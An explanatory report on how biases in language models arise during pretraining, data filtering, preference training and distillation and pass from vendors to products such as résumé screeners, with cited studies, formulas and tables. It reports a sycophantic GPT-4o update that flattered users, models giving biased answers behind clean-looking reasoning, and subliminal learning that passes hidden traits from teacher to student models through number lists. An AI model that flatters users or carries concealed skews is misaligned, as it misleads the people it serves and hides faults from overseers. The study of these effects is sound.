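# Undiscovered bias in language models: how it passes into products, and why research by vendors matters

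## What is an undiscovered bias, and how does a language model reach a product?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. That ability is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents, write code or score a job application. Few companies train such models, because developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Many other companies build products on their models. The company that trains a model and offers it to others is the vendor. The company that builds a product on it is the customer, and the organisation that uses the finished product on people, such as an employer or a hospital, is the deployer. "Downstream" means later in this chain.

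A bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs that the task does not justify. It is undiscovered if it exists in a model in use but nobody has yet measured and reported it. Many products can be built on one model, so a bias in it can reach people who have never heard of the vendor, and it matters who looks for it.

### What counts as a bias

The word "systematic" excludes one-off mistakes. The clause about the task excludes differences that are part of the job. For example, a program that screens applicants for nursing posts ought to rank licensed nurses above everyone else. International standards bodies use a wider definition, which ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023) gives as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By that definition the nursing program is also biased, though its bias is harmless. Including the task in the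 definition requires a judgement about which differences are acceptable. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argued that nobody who studies bias can avoid such a judgement. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that about a third included no apparent moral reason for treating the bias as a problem. Anyone who reports a bias should therefore explain what is wrong with it and for whom.

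The most familiar biases concern social groups. Researchers usually look for them with a counterfactual test, in which they change one detail, such as the name on a résumé, keep everything else fixed and compare the outputs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an audit from 2026, applied this test to fourteen models acting as résumé screeners. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model in the panel from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. A gap in either direction counts as bias because nothing about the job justifies it.

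A model can also lean towards a country or a political side. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, had seven pairs of models choose between countries in matched scenarios. Each pair was a model before and after the vendor's later rounds of training, and in six of the seven, the later training moved the model towards the developer's own country or region. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how readily 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one country to another. On this measure, however, American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction. Both results may well be right, because choosing a country in a scenario and refusing a request are different behaviours. For a customer, the vendor's home country is therefore a poor guide to how a model will lean in a particular product.

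Some biases are habits of response that have nothing to do with groups or nations. A model may agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy, or favour an answer because of its style. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models can also favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several models write their own versions, and asked the models to choose between them. With the quality of the content controlled, major models preferred their own versions by 67% to 82% on the study's measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. A fairness audit that compares men with women could miss this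 bias even if it affected who got an interview.

Biases also differ in the kind of harm they do. Blodgett and colleagues distinguish representational harm, where a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge that it exists, from allocational harm, where a system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly. A model that writes every nurse as a woman does representational harm even if nobody loses a job. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a test called capability fairness, which requires a model to perform equally well for different groups unless there is a good reason for the difference. A screener that misreads résumés written in one dialect of English would fail this test.

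Researchers often assume that a bad portrayal leads to a bad outcome, and seldom check. Of the 146 papers in the review by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Even after finding a stereotype in generated text, researchers need a separate test to show that somebody missed an interview because of it.

### From vendor to applicant

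A hypothetical résumé screener shows how a language model reaches a product. A small software company (the customer) rents a model from a vendor through an API, an interface that lets the company's software send text to the model and get text back. The customer writes instructions telling the model to score each résumé against a job description. A hotel chain (the deployer) buys the screener and connects it to its careers page. Four hundred people apply for a job, the screener ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top hundred résumés. The chain rejects one applicant, who has a degree from a foreign university.

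Suppose the model gives slightly lower scores to résumés that name foreign universities, and nobody knows. Each party sees a different part of what happened.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The training data, the model's internals, earlier versions, its own test results, and customers' text so far as contracts allow | Who got an interview, and what the employer really needed |
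| Customer | Its own instructions, the scores, the vendor's published documents | The training data; the internals of a closed model; who got the job |
| Deployer | The applicants, the scores, the people it hired | The instructions, and often which model is underneath |
| Applicant | Their own résumé and the rejection | The score, the other applicants, perhaps the use of software at all |

The hotel chain has both the scores and the outcomes, but too few applicants to notice the bias. If half of the 400 applicants had foreign degrees and the screener treated everyone alike, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four percentage points between the two groups' shortlisting rates. The largest racial gap in the 2026 hiring audit was about three points, and that audit used more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. The vendor can quickly run a test of that size, provided it thinks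 to check foreign universities. The customer can also run one with only the API and some money, but it will not learn from the result where the skew came from.

Real products are built in much the same way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 company teams that had deployed AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps). Seventeen of the 20 relied on closed models, whose internals the customer cannot inspect. Ten combined several models, so a real screener may inherit skews from more than one of them. Three quarters of the teams had no formal set of test cases with known right answers, and depended on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Those methods work well for catching plainly wrong answers, but are less likely to expose a small skew spread across thousands of individually reasonable scores.

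### How vendors train a model and customers adapt it

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data and computing power. The vendor gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filters out duplicates and some harmful material. It then trains the model to predict each piece of text from what came before. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to minimise $-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word or word fragment and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

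Post-training turns the base model into something a customer would pay for. OpenAI describes its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People at the vendor choose the signals and decide how much each one counts, so post-training can add new skews as well as remove old ones.

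Prompting is the cheapest way for a customer to fit a model to a task. The customer writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the product sends them with every request. This leaves the vendor's weights unchanged. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training. In their wider survey, about half of the deployed systems used prompts of fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments), although a few used more than 10,000.

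Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. The customer continues training the model on its own examples, which for the résumé screener might be past applications, each with the recruiter's decision. The customer still starts from the vendor's model, and its examples may also be biased if past recruiters were. Five of the 20 teams fine-tuned on examples at least some of the time, and one used reinforcement learning. The teams complained that the work was expensive and that they had to repeat it whenever the vendor released a new version.

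Prompting and fine-tuning are both called adaptation. Researchers call a bias intrinsic if they measure it in the model before adaptation, and downstream if they measure it in the adapted model as it performs its task. Bias transfer occurs when an intrinsic bias carries over into a downstream one, and experiments are needed to determine how much this happens.

### Unknown, unpublished, unread

A customer can be unaware of a bias because nobody has measured it, even if the general phenomenon is already known. When Xu and colleagues began their work, computer scientists had already documented in benchmark tests that models prefer their own writing, but nobody had measured how this preference affects hiring. An employer using a model to read résumés in 2024 therefore had a problem that was still undiscovered in that product.

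A vendor may also know about a bias and not disclose it. The bias still counts as undiscovered, because the definition requires somebody to report it, and a private finding doesn't help the people downstream. Outsiders can hardly tell how common this is. In the closest documented case, the vendor suspected a problem but had not confirmed it. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later wrote that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, because its release process had no test for sycophancy and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI could have measured the sycophancy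 it suspected, but nobody outside the company could have known about that suspicion.

In other cases the vendor publishes the finding but it never reaches the people building the product, partly because of poor documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies of model cards, the documents that accompany a released model. According to these studies, the cards tend to concentrate on the model's design, training data and intended use, and to be weak on its limitations and how it was tested. This is evidence that the documents are poor, not that customers don't read them, but the effect on a small software company is much the same. More research by vendors would help with the biases nobody has measured. It wouldn't help a customer who never opens the document, and it helps with private findings only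 if the vendor publishes them.

### What OpenAI told its first customers

Customers encountered the case for vendors doing this research in the first months of the commercial market. In May 2020, OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and included a short study of the model's biases on gender, race and religion.

For gender, OpenAI's researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male. They also averaged a score over all the occupations:

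$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{jobs}} \log \frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{context})}$$

A score of zero would mean no lean toward male or female words on average. GPT-3 scored −1.11, which, if the logarithm is natural, makes male words about three times as likely as female ones for a typical occupation. When the researchers added "competent" before each occupation, as in "The competent detective was a", the score fell to −2.14, or more than eight to one on the same assumption. With "incompetent", the score was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

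To study race, the researchers generated 800 texts from each of a set of prompts and scored how positive the words accompanying each race were. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models they compared, and "Asian" had the highest in three. They warned that their prompts deliberately raised the subject of race, and that a passage about slavery, for example, would lower a score even if it wasn't hostile. For religion, the words "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared near Islam more often than near other faiths. The researchers called this analysis preliminary, and Amodei, in OpenAI's press statement on the paper, called it a first step, with further work under way.

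On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened its API, and companies such as Quizlet and Reddit joined the private trial. Critics soon raised concerns about bias. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, publicly objected that GPT-3 easily produced toxic language. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety review was part of the reason for starting with a closed trial (Axios, *The continuing problem of AI bias*). That September, a team from the Allen Institute for AI published tests of GPT-2, the previous model. Team member Maarten Sap told Vanian (2020), in *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic*, that careless use of such models by businesses "can really backfire". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a newly updated answer in the API's FAQ.

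In that answer, which it had updated on September 18, OpenAI (2020) told customers that the models "do exhibit biases that will be reflected in generated text". It promised usage guidelines, tools for spotting and reducing harmful bias, and its own research into how bias appears, to improve its documentation and models. It also wrote that bias arises from the interaction between a system and the setting in which people use it, so it would work with developers on monitoring and human review.

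The promise of research and the remark about settings are slightly in tension. If part of the bias appears only in a hotel chain's hiring process, the vendor needs the customer's help to find it, however much it studies the model. The customer depends on the vendor for anything that requires the training data or the weights. OpenAI was in effect describing work that vendors and customers have to share, and promising to do the vendor's part.

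In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that it had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact rather than a production system, and so had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also criticised existing tests as too narrow, citing one that measures only occupational gender bias, and described outside research as vital. Some outside researchers had already worked to root out anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which noted that people were using such models directly for tasks like summarising the news.

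The 2020 figures are out of date and could mislead a customer who still relied on them. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are all public, write short stories about workers without stating their gender. Even before post-training, the model made more of the workers women than American labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. In a closer study of 15 occupations, every later stage of training raised the odds of a female character further, until they were 3.14 times the base model's. The method differs from OpenAI's, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, a company that had read the GPT-3 paper and told a product built on OLMo 3 to correct for a male default would push most occupations further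 from the real workforce.

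## How does a model pick up bias from its training data?

A model picks up many of its biases by learning to predict text well. If its corpus (the collection of text it trains on) links a group with a job or a trait, learning that link helps the model predict the next word. The vendor also chooses what to filter out, whose preferences to train the model on and which other models it learns from, and these choices can strengthen the bias, reverse it or add another.

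### Learning the odds

Suppose the phrase "the surgeon said that" occurs 100 times in a corpus, and the next word is "he" in 80 cases and "she" in 20. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to "he", leaving $1-p$ for "she". Its average loss on these sentences is

$$L(p) = -0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.8$, where it is 0.500 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). An even split gives a loss of 0.693. A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.929, because its loss on the 20 sentences with "she" would be so high. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, and doesn't by itself exaggerate them.

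The exaggeration can come later, when a product turns probabilities into words. If the software draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, "he" appears 80% of the time, but this rises to 100% if the software always takes the more likely word. Many APIs offer a temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the 80% becomes 94%. So two products built on the same model can show different amounts of the same bias.

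The counts don't explain the 80. Perhaps most surgeons in the period were men, or journalists preferred to interview the men, or novelists assumed that surgeons were male. The loss is the same in each case, and also if one article with "he" in it appears on fifty websites, because every copy counts as another example unless the vendor removes it. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) lists duplicates among the flaws in pretraining data, along with corrupted text, toxic content and concepts that appear too rarely for the model to learn properly.

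Pronouns are easy to count, but a model learns other associations the same way, including ones nobody thinks to count. If web pages praise domestic universities more often than foreign ones, a model lowers its loss by predicting praise more often after the name of a domestic university. The hotel chain's résumé screener could inherit that association, even though nobody at the vendor or the software company wrote a rule about universities.

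### What the corpus contains

Few outsiders can check what data a commercial model was trained on, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers publish their data. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the datasets behind OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used two language models to label each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the four pretraining datasets, about 5% of documents leaned left or right, and for every right-leaning document there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning ones. The share of political documents was lower in OLMo 3's two post-training datasets, at about 2.5%, but the ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents were higher, at 4.46 and 6.28 to 1.

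The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the positions the models took on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the pattern before post-training. This fits the account above, though the comparison covered only eight issues and a correlation can't establish the cause. The classifier also made mistakes, assigning 14% of the neutral articles in a test set of news to a side. News is probably harder to label than the average web page, but when some 95% of a corpus is neutral, mislabelling even a small percentage of the neutral documents could account for a good part of those labelled political.

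Experiments that add text to a model's training are better evidence of cause. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, describes one such experiment. Researchers found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora and continued a model's pretraining on that content. Afterwards, the model was more favourable to the Chinese government.

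### What the filters take out

Vendors filter the text they collect and train only on what remains. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, evaluates 16 automated filters and describes how they work. Language filters keep text that a small model classifies as, say, English. Quality filters often score a page by its resemblance to sources the developer has designated as good. Other filters estimate how toxic a page is, and some newer ones use a language model to judge its quality.

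A filter of this sort inherits the biases of the text its designers chose as the standard. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Minority dialects and languages with little written material online are poorly represented in the filtered data, partly because language filters often fail to recognise them. A model trained on less text in a dialect is worse at predicting it, and may misinterpret a résumé written in it.

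Filters that select training data for quality do not necessarily remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that most of the toxic content passed through a quality classifier trained on 100,000 documents, half of them high-quality.

The problem with filters aimed directly at harm is that many of them react to words. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters over English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One was a list of sexual vocabulary that developers had used to clean the training data of T5, an older Google model. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of them and another classifier 0.4%. A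 list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than of cisgender mentions (5.7%). How often mentions of a group are flagged therefore depends heavily on which filter a vendor picks.

The researchers calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that three quarters of all text about transgender people is removed. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they judged, but the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. The researchers also didn't train one model with the filter and one without, so the audit doesn't show how filtering changes a model. It does show that a measure meant to reduce harm can remove ordinary text about particular groups, and a vendor who checks only the remaining text won't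 notice.

### How post-training adds a bias

Post-training often includes preference training, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the vendor then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

The usual formula for the reward model says that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

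$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward model fits their choices best with a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The next step can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard result for the model that comes out of such training:

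$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how far training follows the reward instead of staying close to the starting model. In our example, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, a model that was evenly split would give A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. With $\beta$ at 5, it would give A 88% of the time and B only 12% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

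The formula also shows why the starting model still matters. In the surgeon example, the odds were four to one in favour of "he", so a reward for "she" has to multiply the odds of "she" by four to make the two equally likely. A stronger reward skews the model towards women. Something like this may have happened to OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues found that every later stage raised the odds of a female character, though they did not trace the rise to a reward of this kind.

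The reward model reflects the pretrained language model that developers usually build it from, as well as what raters want. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". Across 54 prompts, the Llama models leaned towards words about individual achievement and the Gemma models towards words about relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference.

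To see whether more preference data would remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained their own reward models with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference, and even that was not enough with models built on Alibaba's Qwen. These were small models, with two or three billion weights, and their one-word answers are very different from hiring decisions. Preferring "Freedom" to "Love" also does little obvious harm. But a vendor who uses a reward model to correct a language model may be adding a second set of biases from the reward model's own pretraining, and will not find them by inspecting the raters' choices.

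### How post-training hides one

Preference training changes a model based on what raters can see. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mainly teaches models to avoid openly biased language, while bias can still enter by other routes, such as a model's reaction to a writer's dialect. The paper's own experiment used BBQ, a test with questions about two people from different social groups. Some of the questions don't give enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "unknown".

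The models answered between 0.16% and 2.28% of those questions wrong, depending on the model and the instructions. In most conditions, about half to four fifths of the wrong answers matched the stereotype. The researchers also labelled the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In two Qwen models, the best predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, where the reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt and returned to the same options. Openly stereotyped remarks were a weaker predictor, so a reviewer who searched the reasoning for offensive language would miss some of the biased answers.

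When the larger Qwen model was told to watch for bias, its error rate on questions without enough information to answer fell from 1.30% to 0.16%. On questions that the text did answer, its error rate rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because it answered "unknown" when it should have named someone. The experiment is evidence that a model can use clean language and still give biased answers. It can't show that preference training caused the concealment, because it didn't compare models before and after that training.

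### Text written by other models

Vendors increasingly train models on the output of other models, which write example answers, rate responses and help filter web pages. In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the training signal for another (the student). This is cheaper than paying people, but it can introduce a bias that the student's original corpus did not contain.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest case, in which a model trains on its own writing. They had Llama-3.1-8B write professional biographies and mixed these with real ones, with the synthetic share ranging from zero to 50%. In most versions, they prompted the model to write with a particular gender bias. After fine-tuning on the mix, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their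 biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, with a larger increase for men.

In one version, the researchers added no deliberate bias. The prompt asked for biographies without mentioning gender, and the model wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of six professions. Yet this version produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations, so counting men and women in a synthetic dataset is a poor check on what a model will learn from it. When the researchers repeated the process over several rounds, adding new real data each time, the recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women.

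The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, biased synthetic data lowered the salaries the model recommended for men and raised those for women. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's earlier post-training had made the model sensitive to gender bias and that the new data reinforced this, but they did not test this explanation. Their work covers only gender and culture, and mostly models trained on their own output.

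A vendor could at least read such biographies before using them. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against, because the training data has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual procedure. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it quite often names the owl.

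Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to the fine-tuning method. LoRA saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained every weight. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at intermediate ranks to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which has to be larger at low ranks. Once they tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat 87% of the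 time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did pass on the trait when they supplied far more data, so LoRA strengthens the effect but doesn't cause it.

Nief and colleagues also observed that the trait often faded when the instructions at test time differed from those in training, and the correction does not affect this observation. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the original instructions and 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before any training. A customer who writes new instructions for a product may therefore suppress such a trait without knowing it was there, or bring it back by changing the instructions again.

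Transfer also depends heavily on how closely the teacher and student models are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied one property at a time in small open models. They compared each student's preference with that of control students that had learned from a teacher without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
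|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (Pythia, 160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Results for Pythia models unless stated; the rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's animal.*

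Part of the signal was simply how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. The new lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The teacher's preference for bears or elephants had slightly changed how often it produced each number, and learning to match those frequencies moved the student towards the same preference.

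These findings concern preferences such as fondness for animals, in fairly small models. None of the three papers tested whether a model can pass on a prejudice against foreign degrees through lists of numbers. Still, deleting every mention of a group from a teacher model's output doesn't guarantee that the student model won't pick up the teacher's attitude to that group. The risk is greatest when a vendor trains a model on the output of a closely related one, and only the vendor is likely to know that it has done so.

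### Pretraining against instruction data

Bias can enter a model at many stages, and Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of two of them, pretraining and finetuning. They studied cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. For example, a model might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same.

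Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and OLMo's developers had used it for their own version. Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks, and Google had used it for T5. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on its own dataset and on the other's, a swap they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples, for a total of twelve models.

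The researchers then tested each model for 32 biases. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version containing something that should make no difference. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it should exceed 74%. The difference gives a score between −1 and 1, and a model's 32 scores form its profile. The researchers then compared the profiles to see which were similar. Models that share an instruction dataset should have similar profiles if that data creates the biases, while a model should keep its profile after the swap if pretraining creates them.

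Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The researchers measured the grouping with a silhouette score, which is 1 when every model is close to its own group and far from the other, and about zero when the groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. A clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups without using labels also scored 0.104. On a more detailed profile, with a score for each test scenario, it separated the OLMo models from the T5 models with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

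A score of 0.104 is still low, and the two families overlap a good deal. On the detailed profile, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect (0.034, compared with 0.066 for pretraining). Chance also played a part. The average scores over three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' fine-tuned versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The experiment also found that instruction tuning can affect bias. Before tuning, both models scored close to zero on a test of whether they judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, so testing only the base models would have found almost no sign of this bias. After the developers' own tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on one form of the test. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent tendency from pretraining that fine-tuning reveals.

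The study has other limits. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training data, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between them. To save money, the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have left the models closer to their starting points. Both models are small and old, and neither went through the long reinforcement learning that vendors now use. The results are best read as showing that instruction data of this kind adjusts a model's bias profile more than it replaces it. The large shift in OLMo 3's gender odds suggests that a modern vendor's whole post-training process can change the profile more.

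### An audit by changing names

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), a much larger study, compared models with and without instruction tuning, and models of different sizes. It used sentences in which the evidence already settles the answer, and changed only the name of the politician, country or company. For example, if a sentence reports that a government's funding claims collapsed when its partners checked them, the government is not credible, whether it is Sweden's or Algeria's. The audit covered 16 models with downloadable weights, in English, Russian and Chinese, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

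The score for each name is its distance from the average name, in standard deviations. On average, politicians from the centre to the left scored 0.040, and those on the right and far right scored −0.052. This gap is a large effect (a Cohen's d of 0.96), nearly as wide as the typical spread of scores within each group, and it recurred across models and languages. When the models judged leadership, however, far-right politicians scored slightly above the others. Women scored higher than men, at 0.075 against −0.019. Western countries averaged 0.277 and countries of the Global South −0.053. Israel scored above average on three tasks, but −0.427 on whether a country had broken international law. Prompts in Russian or Chinese produced smaller deviations than English ones, but didn't reverse the preference for Western countries.

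These numbers measure how the models treat names, not the merits of a politician or a country. They are also relative, so a model that was too harsh on everybody would look unbiased. Some of the associations may come from accurate reporting, such as a link between TEPCO and risk learned from coverage of the disaster at its Fukushima nuclear plant. Such an association becomes a bias when it changes the model's answer to a question that the input sentence already settles.

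Instruction-tuned models showed less bias than base models, though in the same directions. This agrees with the cross-tuning result, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because Elbouanani and colleagues give the same pair of averages, 0.346 and 0.432, for both the overall amount of bias and its variation between languages. They also report a very small effect for the overall amount.

Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones, at 0.105 against 0.076. Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern, with the gap between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love" generally widening as the models got larger. This may be because larger models learn the associations in their training data more thoroughly, though neither study tested this. A customer who moves to a larger model for better answers may not get a fairer one. The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because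 testing them on this scale through an API would have cost too much.

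## Does the bias remain when a customer adapts the model?

Some of the bias usually remains, and how much depends on how the customer adapts the model. If the customer only writes a prompt, the product's biases tend to follow the same pattern as the model's, though they are often smaller. If the customer fine-tunes on a large dataset of its own, that data can affect the product's biases more than anything the model learned earlier. Fine-tuning can also weaken the vendor's fairness training, even when the customer's data contains nothing objectionable.

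The idea that bias remains after a customer adapts a model is called the bias transfer hypothesis, a name that comes from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022). Its strong form holds that the stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into the tasks customers train it for, and do harm there. A weaker form holds that the pretrained model accounts for most of the harm in those tasks. If the hypothesis is right, a vendor that removes a bias from its model removes it for every customer at once. Otherwise, the hotel chain's résumé screener could still mark down foreign degrees after the vendor had fixed the model.

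### Biographies and Wikipedia comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words in sentences, for two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies. The second was to recognise toxic comments, using just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

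For the biographies, they measured downstream bias with the true positive rate, which is the share of people in an occupation whom the model assigns to it correctly. The measure for occupation $y$ is a ratio of two such rates:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\ \text{she/her})}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\ \text{he/him})}$$

Here $Y$ is the person's real occupation and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's guess. A ratio of 1 means the model does equally well on both sets of biographies. For surgeons the ratio was about 0.77, which means the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". An employer using such a tool to find surgeons would miss more of the women. For the comments, the researchers measured how errors varied with the group a comment mentioned, since a filter that wrongly flags the word "gay" can silence people who use that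 word.

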